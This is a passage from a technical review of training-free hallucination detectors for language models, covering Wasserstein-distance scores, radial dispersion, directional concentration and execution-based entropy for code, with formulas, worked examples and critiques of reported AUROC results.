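The bandwidth $b$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the detector sets it to the median of the nonzero distances for that prompt. The constant $\epsilon$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. After adding a small number $\alpha$ to the diagonal of $S$, the detector computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and then

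$$\text{EigenWD} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^p\right)^{1/p}}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^2\right)^{1/2}}, \qquad p = 0.1$$

The ratio is 1 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, as would happen if all answers were the same and $\alpha$ were zero. It reaches its maximum, $K^{1/p-1/2}$, when all eigenvalues are equal. For ten answers, this is about 3.2 billion. Because the maximum depends on $K$, EigenWD values computed from different numbers of samples are not comparable.

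A small $p$ makes the score roughly a count of the eigenvalues that are not close to zero. Raised to the power 0.1, an eigenvalue of 6.5 adds 1.2 to the sum and one of 0.4 adds 0.9. Ding and colleagues tried several values of $p$ on CoQA and found that AUROC rose as $p$ fell and was lowest at $p = 1$. CoQA is also one of their test sets, so choosing $p$ this way may slightly inflate their results on it.

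### How EigenWD loses the scale of the distances

Multiplying every distance by the same factor does not change the score, because the bandwidth is the median distance and the factor cancels in $S_{ij}$. Suppose ten answers are all exactly $d$ apart. The median is then $d$, every off-diagonal similarity is $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.607, and the eigenvalues are 6.46 once and 0.39 nine times. EigenWD is about 820 million whether $d$ is 0.5 or 50. The constant $\epsilon$ would affect this result only for distances of around a thousandth.

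Ten paraphrases of one correct answer and ten incompatible fabrications can therefore get the same score if each set is evenly spread. Similarly, tripling the distances between places in the birthplace example leaves EigenWD unchanged. A distance-based score was supposed to fix semantic entropy's failure to account for how far apart answers are, but the choice of bandwidth reintroduces the problem.

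Repeated wording can even make EigenWD rank two sets of answers in the wrong order. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, ten differently worded paraphrases of one answer, all 0.5 apart, score about 820 million, while five copies of "Paris" and five of "Lyon" score about 12 million. Exact copies have identical vectors, so the second set has only two non-negligible eigenvalues. EigenWD therefore rates the paraphrases as riskier, although they all agree. AvgWD is 0.5 for the paraphrases and 0.56 times the distance between "Paris" and "Lyon" for the other set, so it ranks them correctly as long as that distance exceeds 0.9.

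These cases are constructed, and EigenWD can still rank many real prompts correctly if a model that is making things up also tends to vary its wording more. Its success would then depend on the pattern of differences within each prompt, not on how large they are.

AvgWD keeps the size of the differences between answers, but its scale depends on the model, so a threshold chosen for one Llama model won't suit a Qwen model. The scale can also vary between prompts for the same model, for instance between one-word answers and worked calculations, and AvgWD doesn't correct for this.

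### The robustness theorem

Ding and colleagues prove that small changes to the hidden states cause only small changes in AvgWD. Let $Z_i$ be the matrix of token vectors for answer $i$, with $m_i$ tokens, and let $Z_i'$ be a slightly altered version with the same number of tokens. The root-mean-square distance that a token's vector moves is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\lVert Z_i - Z_i' \rVert_F}{\sqrt{m_i}}$$

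where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The theorem states that

$$\left|\text{AvgWD} - \text{AvgWD}'\right| \le \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\varepsilon_i$$

If no answer's vectors move by more than 0.01 on average in this sense, AvgWD changes by at most 0.02.

The proof uses one possible transport plan from an answer to its altered version, which sends each token to its own new position. The W2 distance between the two versions is therefore at most $\varepsilon_i$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between answers $i$ and $j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_j$. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

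This protection has some practical value because hidden states change slightly with the numerical precision at which a model runs. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a classifier on hidden states, and its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally used one precision for training and another for testing. AvgWD has no trained weights that could become mismatched with the vectors, and the theorem bounds any change in AvgWD in proportion to how far the vectors move.

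However, the bound applies to the vectors, not to whether the answers are true. Ten copies of the same false answer have an AvgWD of 0, and altering their vectors slightly leaves it near 0. The theorem even implies that some false answers may be hard to detect with AvgWD. If a true answer and a false one of equal length have nearly the same hidden states, swapping one for the other is a small perturbation, so AvgWD must stay nearly the same. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D could be such a pair. The theorem also does not limit how much AvgWD varies between batches of ten answers, because a new batch contains different tokens.

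For EigenWD, Ding and colleagues prove only a local version, with an unspecified constant that depends on $p$, $\alpha$ and the largest distance. The proof also assumes a fixed bandwidth, but the detector recalculates it for each prompt.

### Results on five open models

The main experiment used three Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were CoQA, SQuAD, competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, and summarising news articles from CNN/DailyMail. Ding and colleagues labelled wrong outputs automatically, using overlap with a reference answer for CoQA and SQuAD, and GPT-4o's verdict for MATH-500 and CNN/DailyMail. They compared their scores with discrete semantic entropy, EigenScore, effective rank, length-normalised entropy and lexical similarity, which measures the overlap in wording between sampled answers. Every method used the same ten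 answers.

The table gives each model's average AUROC over the four tasks.

| Model | AvgWD | EigenWD | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.715 (lexical similarity) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.723 (lexical similarity) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.718 (discrete semantic entropy) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.691 (discrete semantic entropy) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 (EigenScore) |

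The better of the two Wasserstein scores beat the best baseline by 0.010 to 0.028. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, AvgWD averaged 0.726, EigenWD 0.724 and discrete semantic entropy 0.704. Effective rank, lexical similarity and EigenScore were all within 0.004 of semantic entropy. Only length-normalised entropy was far behind, at 0.621.

A baseline beat both Wasserstein scores in three combinations of dataset and model. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.726, EigenWD 0.722 and AvgWD 0.713. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.729, AvgWD 0.726 and EigenWD 0.712. On CoQA with Qwen3-32B, lexical similarity scored 0.758 and AvgWD 0.746. The Wasserstein scores had their largest leads over the best baseline on CoQA with Llama-3.2-3B, where EigenWD led by 0.035, and on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, where AvgWD led by 0.032.

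Counting the better of the two scores in each row overstates the method's performance, because a user has to choose one score beforehand. AvgWD alone beat all five baselines in 16 of the 20 rows and tied with the best baseline in another. EigenWD beat all five in 13, and on Qwen3-8B at least one baseline beat it on every task. On this evidence, AvgWD is the safer default. Ding and colleagues suggest that the Llama models' fabrications split into separate groups of answers, which favours EigenWD, while the Qwen models' fabrications are simply further apart. They describe this pattern after seeing the results and do not test it on held-out models.

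*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) gives some outside support for the strong showing of lexical similarity, but it is better evidence that rankings of these methods are unstable than that word overlap is superior. In a test of a compressed version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 200 trivia questions, word overlap had an AUROC of 0.836 and semantic entropy had 0.691. On a Qwen model of similar size, semantic entropy came first. The Llama model answered only 12 questions correctly and the Qwen model 5, and the methods' confidence intervals overlapped on both models.

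### What margins of 0.01 to 0.03 show

Ding and colleagues do not report error bars, results from repeated runs or the number of questions they used. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) indicates how large the uncertainty could be. It gives 95% intervals for ten detectors on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, calculated by resampling the test questions. The intervals were about ±0.02 with nearly 2,000 questions, ±0.04 with 1,000 and ±0.08 with 150 to 200. They reflect only the choice of questions, so sampling new answers would add variation.

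For MATH-500, which has 500 problems, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an estimate. *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene activity, uses it to calculate the standard error of an AUROC $A$ with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative cases:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. If the test used all 500 problems, the model got half of them wrong, and $A$ was 0.72, then the standard error would be 0.023 and the 95% interval about ±0.044.

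That interval is too wide for comparing two detectors, because both score the same questions and an unusually easy set tends to raise both AUROCs. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* therefore divides the difference by a standard error that accounts for this correlation. For two scores with equal standard errors and a correlation $\rho$ between their estimated AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is $SE\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With a fairly high correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference on MATH-500 would be about ±0.028. The largest lead that either Wasserstein score had on MATH-500 was 0.027, so none of the five MATH-500 rows would show a clear difference between the new scores and the best baseline. The two wins for semantic entropy, by 0.003 and 0.004, are also inconclusive.

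Resampling the questions would have settled much of this with little extra work. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does so for a different detector: it draws a new set of questions 1,000 times, recalculates both AUROCs each time and counts how often the leading detector stays ahead. The paper describes its method as matching a semantic score where its lead over that score was not significant. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the leading detector's interval overlapped at least one other detector's on every dataset, and on long answers a different way of pooling the results changed which detector came first.

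AvgWD beat the best of five baselines in most of the 20 rows. Together the rows are stronger evidence than any one of them, because noise in individual rows should partly cancel in an average. They are not 20 independent trials, since all five models answered questions from the same four datasets and the same research group chose the settings. Still, AvgWD most likely has a small average advantage on these tasks. The margins do not show that it would be the best detector for any particular model and task, and no independent group appears to have tested either score. *OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors but includes neither.

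It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from transport. The squared W2 between two answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \lVert \bar\mu - \bar\nu \rVert^2 + W_2^2(\mu_0,\nu_0)$$

The squared W2 distance between two answers is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared distance between their average token vectors $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$, which takes almost no computation. The second is the squared W2 distance that remains after shifting both token clouds so that their averages coincide, and only this part needs a transport plan. Ding and colleagues do not include a baseline that uses the first part alone, which would show how much the transport solver adds.

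Hidden states may also add less than their success as stand-alone signals suggests. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the signals available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states to it raised AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on the other. AvgWD's average lead of 0.024 over lexical similarity falls between those two gains.

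### Temperature and number of answers

A moderate temperature worked best when Ding and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at five temperatures, as Kuhn and colleagues found for semantic entropy. With Qwen3-8B, AvgWD averaged 0.637 at a temperature of 0.1, rose to 0.701 at 0.5 and 0.703 at 0.7, and fell to 0.678 at 0.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigenWD rose from 0.692 at 0.1 to 0.735 at 0.5 and fell back to about 0.69 at 0.9.

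These changes are larger than the gaps between detectors. A Wasserstein score at a poorly chosen temperature does worse than most of the baselines at a good one. The Wasserstein scores' lead also depends on the temperature. At 0.9, effective rank matched EigenWD on Llama-3.1-8B and beat AvgWD by more than 0.01. Anyone whose provider fixes the temperature at 1 would be outside the tested range.

Sampling more answers helped only slightly. Going from 10 to 20 answers raises the number of distances from 45 to 190, but AvgWD's average rose only from 0.701 to 0.705 on Qwen3-8B, and EigenWD's from 0.735 to 0.744 on Llama-3.1-8B. Some baselines gained more. On the Llama model, lexical similarity rose from 0.705 to 0.731, which cut EigenWD's lead over it from 0.030 to 0.013. No experiment used fewer than ten answers, so the results don't show how well either score would work with the three or five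 that a busy service might sample.

The same experiments include a variant labelled L1, which presumably takes its vectors from the last layer instead of the middle one. It lowered AvgWD from 0.701 to 0.673 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.732 to 0.730 on Llama-3.1-8B. The drop on Qwen3-8B put AvgWD behind four of the five baselines.

### Closed models read by a second model

Ding and colleagues apply their scores to closed models, whose hidden states are inaccessible, by running the closed model's answers through an open model. The open model processes each answer token by token as if it had generated the text, a technique called teacher forcing, and the detector uses the open model's hidden states. The scatter still comes from the closed model's sampling, but the distances depend on how the open model represents the text.

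The test covered GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-chat, each with three readers. Because these models made few mistakes on CoQA and SQuAD, Ding and colleagues used harder questions from SciQ (science questions), NQ-open (general questions that people had typed into Google), and MATH-500. They report results only for EigenWD. The table shows its AUROC with ten answers, and its average alongside the average for effective rank computed from the same reader.

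| Closed model | Reader | SciQ | NQ-open | MATH-500 | EigenWD average | Effective rank average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-2-7B | 0.603 | 0.641 | 0.788 | 0.677 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.833 | 0.696 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.655 | 0.676 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Llama-2-7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.889 | 0.774 | 0.732 |
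| DeepSeek-chat | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Qwen3-8B | 0.610 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 0.708 | 0.718 |

With ten answers, EigenWD ranked first in 11 of the 18 combinations of model, reader and dataset, and its average was below effective rank's for three of the six model-reader pairs. These results are more mixed than Ding and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms all baselines on closed models. The pair they highlight in the main text, DeepSeek-chat with Llama-2-7B as the reader, has the highest average of the six.

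Results were weakest on SciQ, where EigenWD's AUROC with ten answers was between 0.60 and 0.65, not far above guessing. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-7B, it had the lowest AUROC of all six methods. Sampling more answers did not solve the problem. With 20 answers from GPT-4o-mini, EigenWD scored about 0.62 with every reader, while the best baseline scored between 0.64 and 0.65. No method did well on these questions, so the problem may be the answers more than the distance. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's answers vary little when it is wrong about science.

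In some cases, the choice of reader mattered more than the choice of score. On DeepSeek-chat's answers to MATH-500, EigenWD had an AUROC of 0.889 with Llama-2-7B and 0.747 with Qwen3-8B. Lexical similarity, a simple word-overlap score that uses only the text, had an AUROC of 0.834 with every reader, so the closed model's answers were evidently the same each time. Switching readers moved EigenWD from clearly above lexical similarity to clearly below it. No reader was best throughout, and finding a good one requires labelled examples, which a training-free detector is not supposed to need.

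Other research supports the idea that one model's hidden states carry information about errors in another's text. Rathmayr and colleagues had four open models read passages, questions and answers written by six other models. A simple classifier on the reading models' middle-layer states detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also detects contradictions of a source text from a second model's hidden states. Both methods use labelled examples to learn which direction in the vector space matters, and both give the reading model the source text. A Wasserstein distance between two sampled answers gives every direction equal weight, including those that reflect only style.

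## Spread of whole-answer embeddings

A sentence transformer can reduce each sampled answer to one vector, so ten answers become ten points instead of ten clouds of points. Measuring the spread of these points takes a few lines of arithmetic and no optimal transport solver. This method also works for closed models.

### The Radial Dispersion Score

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, add up each answer's distance from the average answer. They scale the embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_K$ to length 1 and compute their average $\bar u$, the centroid. The Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) is

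$$\text{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_i - \bar u \rVert_1$$

The subscript 1 marks the ℓ1 norm, which adds the absolute differences across coordinates. For a difference of (0.3, 0.4), it gives 0.7, whereas the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 0.5.

If the three meanings among the ten answers, split 6/3/1, have the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the centroid is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Each answer in the largest group is 0.8 from it, each in the middle group 1.4, and the single answer 1.8, so RDS is 10.8. These distances can also serve as scores for individual answers, which semantic entropy does not provide. However, the majority answer gets the lowest risk score even when it is false.

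A second version uses the model's token probabilities where they are available. It gives each answer a weight $p_i$ based on its length-normalised likelihood, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\text{RDS}_w = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \lVert u_i - \bar u_w \rVert_1, \qquad \bar u_w = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i u_i$$

Nguyen and colleagues want the weights to reduce the influence of improbable, noisy answers. But sampling already produces likely answers more often, so weighting each draw by its likelihood counts likelihood twice. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and ten draws split eight to two. The weights then put 94% of the mass on the first answer, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

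### Transport to a single point

The weighted score is exactly a W1 distance. The first distribution puts mass $p_i$ on each $u_i$, the second puts all its mass on $\bar u_w$, and the ground cost is ℓ1 distance. Because there is only one destination, the table of moves has a single column, and the fixed total for row $i$ makes its one entry $p_i$. Only one plan exists, so there is nothing to minimise:

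$$W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \lVert u_i - \bar u_w \rVert_1 = \text{RDS}_w$$

With equal weights, RDS divided by $K$ is a W1 distance by the same argument. That average is 1.08 in the example. RDS grows with the number of answers, so totals from five answers cannot be compared with totals from ten.

The identity holds for any central point and any ground cost, so it is not evidence that the score detects fabrication well. It does show that RDS is close to AvgWD, the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of answers. If each answer is a single point, then by the triangle inequality the average pairwise distance, including each answer's zero distance to itself, is between one and two times the average distance to the centroid. The two scores can therefore rank two prompts differently only when the prompts' values on each score are within a factor of two of each other.

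### What the ℓ1 norm changes

Nguyen and colleagues compare RDS with EigenEmbed, the average squared Euclidean distance of the embeddings from their centroid $\bar u$. For vectors of length 1, EigenEmbed equals $1 - \lVert \bar u \rVert^2$. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the vectors sum to zero, as they do when they form two equal and opposite clusters. Nguyen and colleagues argue that RDS stays sensitive in this case.

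The geometry gives that argument little support. When the centroid is zero, every answer is at Euclidean distance 1 from it, so a Euclidean RDS would always be at its maximum too. The ℓ1 version can still vary, but only with the answers' orientation relative to the coordinate axes. Ten answers split between (1,0) and (−1,0) have an RDS of 10. Rotating both clusters by 45 degrees raises it to 14.1, although the answers are no further apart. A zero centroid is probably also rare. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it requires an average cosine similarity of −0.11 between ten answers, whereas answers to one question usually share a subject and much of their wording.

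They also describe EigenScore as the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues. The original EigenScore, by Chen and colleagues, instead averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so the saturation argument applies to EigenEmbed but not to EigenScore.

### Results for radial dispersion

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets: SciQ, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, simple arithmetic, and the mathematical word problems of SVAMP. Nguyen and colleagues counted a greedy answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly (for mathematics) or shared enough of its wording (for science). The weighted score ranked first against nine baselines in 10 of the 16 model-dataset pairs. Its advantage over EigenEmbed was largest in mathematics, reaching 3 to 5 points in several cases.

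Their test of sample size on Falcon3-7B gives less favourable results. The table shows AUROC. Among the baselines, degree averages the dissimilarity between answers as measured with an entailment model, PRO uses the probabilities of the most likely answers, and self-consistency uses the share of samples that agree.

| Dataset | Answers | RDS | Weighted RDS | EigenEmbed | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
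| GPQA | 5 | 0.602 | 0.586 | 0.604 | 0.638 (degree) |
| GPQA | 10 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.662 | 0.663 (degree) |
| GPQA | 20 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 0.643 | 0.656 (degree) |
| GPQA | 40 | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.636 | 0.669 (EigenScore) |
| SVAMP | 5 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.918 (PRO) |
| SVAMP | 10 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.944 (self-consistency) |
| SVAMP | 20 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.921 (PRO) |
| SVAMP | 40 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.941 (self-consistency) |

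Radial dispersion led on both datasets only with ten answers. With five, the best baseline beat both versions of radial dispersion by about 0.04 on each dataset. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of 0.012 there is well within the sampling error that *OpenHalDet* found for tests of that size.

Larger sentence transformers did not help. Replacing the default model, which produces 384 coordinates, with ones that produce 768 or 1,024 lowered AUROC on GPQA by 1.4 to 2.1 points. On SVAMP, the weighted score moved by at most 0.2 points.

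### Where distances and clusters meet

Averaging distances over pairs is closely related to counting clusters. If the distance between two answers is 0 when they have the same meaning and 1 otherwise, the average is the share of pairs that differ in meaning. This estimates the chance that two new answers from the model would differ. For ten answers split into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, 27 of the 45 pairs differ, so the average is 0.60.

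Graded distances add information about how much the groups disagree. If the two larger groups are 0.1 apart and all other groups are 0.9 apart, the average is

$$\frac{18 \times 0.1 + 6 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.9}{45} = 0.22$$

If all three groups are 0.9 apart, it is 0.54. The entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases.

Ecologists have long used a measure of this kind. According to the review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, Rao's quadratic entropy dates from 1982 and was designed for the diversity of biological populations. With $p_i$ as the share of species $i$ and $d_{ij}$ as the difference between two species, it is

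$$Q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

When every distance is 0 or 1, $Q$ becomes the Gini–Simpson index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. For the 6/3/1 split this is 0.54 instead of 0.60, because the formula also pairs each answer with itself. *Biodiversity survey and estimation for line-transect sampling* gives the unbiased version, which leaves those pairs out.

Even with yes-or-no distances, the pairwise average and semantic entropy can rank the riskiness of prompts differently. A 5/5 split has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and 0.56 of its pairs differ. A 7/1/1/1 split has a higher entropy, 0.94 nats, but only 0.53 of its pairs differ. Entropy gives more weight to rare meanings, while the pairwise average gives more to an even split between two answers. Which ordering is better depends on whether errors occur more often with stray answers or with an even split.

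### Directional concentration

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows that, for embeddings of length 1, Rao's $Q$ with cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) equals $1 - \lVert \bar u \rVert^2$, where $\bar u$ is the average embedding. EigenEmbed is the same quantity. The average vector is long when the answers point in much the same direction and short when they scatter.

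Directional Concentration Uncertainty (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) also depends on the length $\lVert \bar u \rVert$. It fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, to the embeddings. The distribution's concentration $\kappa$ is large when the embeddings cluster around one direction, and the uncertainty score is $1/\kappa$. The best-fitting $\kappa$ depends only on $\lVert \bar u \rVert$ and the number of coordinates, and it rises with $\lVert \bar u \rVert$. With the same encoder and answers, the score therefore ranks prompts exactly as EigenEmbed does and has the same AUROC.

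Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared directional concentration with semantic entropy on three older 7-billion-parameter models, using ten answers to each of 300 questions per dataset. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three on TriviaQA, where it led by 0.04 to 0.11. Directional concentration had the higher AUROC in two combinations on NQ-open and one on SQuAD. Most of the 95% intervals were between ±0.06 and ±0.09, so few of these differences are clear.

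The score did better on 150 science questions with images, which the models had to answer with explanations. Its AUROC was 0.67 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.56 with Gemma 3 4B, while semantic entropy was near chance at 0.51 and 0.52. Semantic entropy clusters answers by entailment, which puts it at a disadvantage on such long answers. But the embedding model CLIP was used both to produce the vectors for the score and to identify which option each answer had chosen, so an error in how CLIP represented an answer could affect both.

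### Quadratic entropy for generated code

Programs allow a more direct measure of distance because they can be run. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sample ten programs for a task at a temperature of 0.6 and run them on the same ten inputs. They make these inputs by randomly altering the benchmark's test inputs (fuzzing). Programs that behave identically on all ten inputs form a cluster.

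The distance between two clusters is their average disagreement over the inputs. The disagreement on an input is 0 if both programs return the same output and 1 if the outputs differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. Two programs that return different outputs on one input in ten and the same output on the rest are therefore 0.1 apart.

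He and colleagues compute two scores. Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) is half of Rao's $Q$, because it counts each pair of clusters once. Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy (DSDE) measures only the distance from the cluster $c$ that contains the first program, the one a user would see:

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}, \qquad \text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\, d_{ci}$$

If ten programs fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, and every two clusters are a distance of 1 apart, SDE is 0.27 whichever program comes first. DSDE is 0.4 if the first program is in the largest cluster and 0.9 if it is the one in a cluster by itself.

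The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the first program fails on LiveCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems. DiffTrust also runs the programs and compares them with the first, but it records only whether they disagree, not by how much.

| Model | SDE | DSDE | DiffTrust | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.607 |
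| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.687 |

These margins over semantic entropy, 0.14 to 0.24, are far larger than any from Wasserstein scores on text. Part of the difference must come from running the code, since the semantic entropy baseline used a language model to judge which programs were equivalent. Computing entropy over the same execution clusters would show how much the graded distance adds. DiffTrust is a closer comparison, and DSDE beat it by 0.12 to 0.31, although the two methods also generate their inputs differently.

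The scores depend on inputs that expose differences between programs. When the fuzzer had to generate inputs without the benchmark's examples, DSDE's performance with GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. It was only 0.668 on BigCodeBench, where tasks often allow several valid outputs, so correct programs can produce different ones. Measuring from the first program can also make DSDE less accurate if that program is unusual for the model, which may be why SDE slightly outperformed DSDE with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (0.778 against 0.769). Ten programs that share a bug form a single cluster and score 0 on both measures.

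### What one vector loses

For ordinary text, the distance between two answers is calculated from their embeddings and can miss a difference that matters. Many sentence transformers embed an answer by averaging its token vectors, which discards how the token vectors are distributed around that average. On a number line, an answer with tokens at 0 and 2 has the same average as one with both tokens at 1. The distance between the averages is 0, while W1 and W2 between the two sets of tokens are both 1.

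Averaging also dilutes a local change more than W2 does. If one token in a hundred moves, the average moves by only a tenth of the largest W2 distance that change could produce. The advantage of a single vector is that it can come from a sentence transformer, which developers train to place similar texts close together, while a model's hidden states serve mainly to predict the next token.

An answer with a wrong date is likely to have an embedding close to that of the correct answer when the date is a small part of the text. "The treaty was signed in Münster in October 1648" and the same sentence with 1658 share their subject, place and almost all their words. This need not harm AUROC if correct answers lie even closer together, but paraphrasing can push them further apart. Suppose five of ten answers say 1648 and five say 1658, in otherwise identical wording, and the two versions are 0.02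 apart. The average pairwise distance is 0.011. Ten paraphrases of the correct sentence, all 0.05 apart, would score 0.05 and be rated more than four times as risky.

This problem is smaller for short answers. If a model replies only "1648" every time, the spread is zero, and a reply with any other date raises it. Nguyen and colleagues note that models often repeat correct mathematical solutions word for word, which may partly explain why radial dispersion did much better on SVAMP than on GPQA.

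A kernel that converts distances into similarities can sharpen or blur differences between answers. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) found that embedding similarity could replace an entailment model without making detection worse. As the kernel widened, though, even answers with different meanings received high similarity scores. A narrow kernel separates close answers better but also separates paraphrases.

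### Mixed results on audio and images

Embeddings can also represent answers to questions about sound, pictures and video. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) sampled six answers per question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Their version of RDS averages the Euclidean distances to the centroid, so their results do not test Nguyen and colleagues' ℓ1 formula. The table compares this version's AUROC with that of self-consistency, defined here as the share of answers in the largest cluster.

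| Questions | RDS, Gemini | Self-consistency, Gemini | RDS, MiniCPM | Self-consistency, MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.665 | 0.451 | 0.712 | 0.724 |
| Visual | 0.617 | 0.723 | 0.596 | 0.676 |
| Audio and visual, multiple choice | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.498 | 0.546 |
| Audio and visual, open-ended | 0.589 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.678 |
| Average | 0.604 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.656 |

On Gemini's audio questions, the more the answers agreed, the more likely they were to be wrong. Semantic entropy was misleading in the same way, with an AUROC of 0.447, but dispersion was not. When Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with equal vote shares, dispersion still had an AUROC of 0.751. The extra signal must come from something the vote share omits, such as the distance between groups of answers, how the minority answers are divided, or differences in wording within a group.

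Dispersion did worse than self-consistency everywhere else in the table, so its higher average with Gemini comes entirely from the audio questions. With MiniCPM, it performed at chance on both sets of questions that combined audio and visual material, and holding the vote share constant did not help.

Ghinassi and colleagues also scored how well the steps in the model's written reasoning fitted together and matched the audio or images. Combining those scores with RDS and a second dispersion score raised the average AUROC on Gemini's answers from 0.601 to 0.643, with every category above chance. The combination has to be trained on labelled answers. They recommend a small labelled sample for each type of input even when the combination isn't used, because a score based on agreement can rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones without any visible sign of the error.

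## Distances between an answer and its evidence

Unlike a scatter score, the distance between an answer and its evidence might reveal a self-consistent error. This distance suits retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches relevant passages and the model answers from them. The model can still add claims that the passages do not support. The distance can detect these claims only if they lie further from the passages than supported claims do.

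### Full transport penalises short answers

Suppose the evidence is five sentences at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, each with a fifth of the mass. One answer copies the first sentence, so all its mass is at 0. A transport plan must send a fifth of that mass to each evidence sentence, which gives

$$W_1 = \frac{0+1+2+3+4}{5} = 2$$

A second answer lies at 2.5 and copies none of the sentences. Its W1 is (2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/5 = 1.3, so it looks better supported than the exact quotation. The W2 distances are in the same wrong order, at 2.45 for the quotation and 1.5 for the second answer.

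Because the totals are fixed, every evidence sentence must receive its full share of mass, so the distance measures how completely the answer reproduces the evidence, not whether the evidence supports it. Even the best one-sentence answer, a copy of the middle sentence, scores 1.2. An answer scores 0 only if it restates all five sentences in equal proportion. Retrieved passages usually contain a lot that a good answer leaves out, so short, accurate answers can have large distances.

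### Leaving evidence unmatched

The simplest repair is one-sided transport, which keeps the fixed totals for the answer but drops them for the evidence. Each answer sentence $x_i$, with mass $a_i$, can then send everything to the nearest evidence sentence $y_j$, and the cost becomes

$$\sum_i a_i \min_j c(x_i, y_j)$$

The copied answer now scores 0 and the answer at 2.5 scores 0.5, which is the right order. The calculation needs only a nearest-neighbour search, not a transport solver.

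Partial transport moves only a chosen fraction $m$ of the mass. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* (Arase, Bao and Yokoi, 2023) defines it by replacing the fixed totals with upper limits. Each answer sentence sends at most its mass, each evidence sentence receives at most its share, and the total moved is $m$. Getting the right order in the example then depends on $m$.

| Fraction moved | Copy of the first sentence | Answer at 2.5 |
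|---|---|---|
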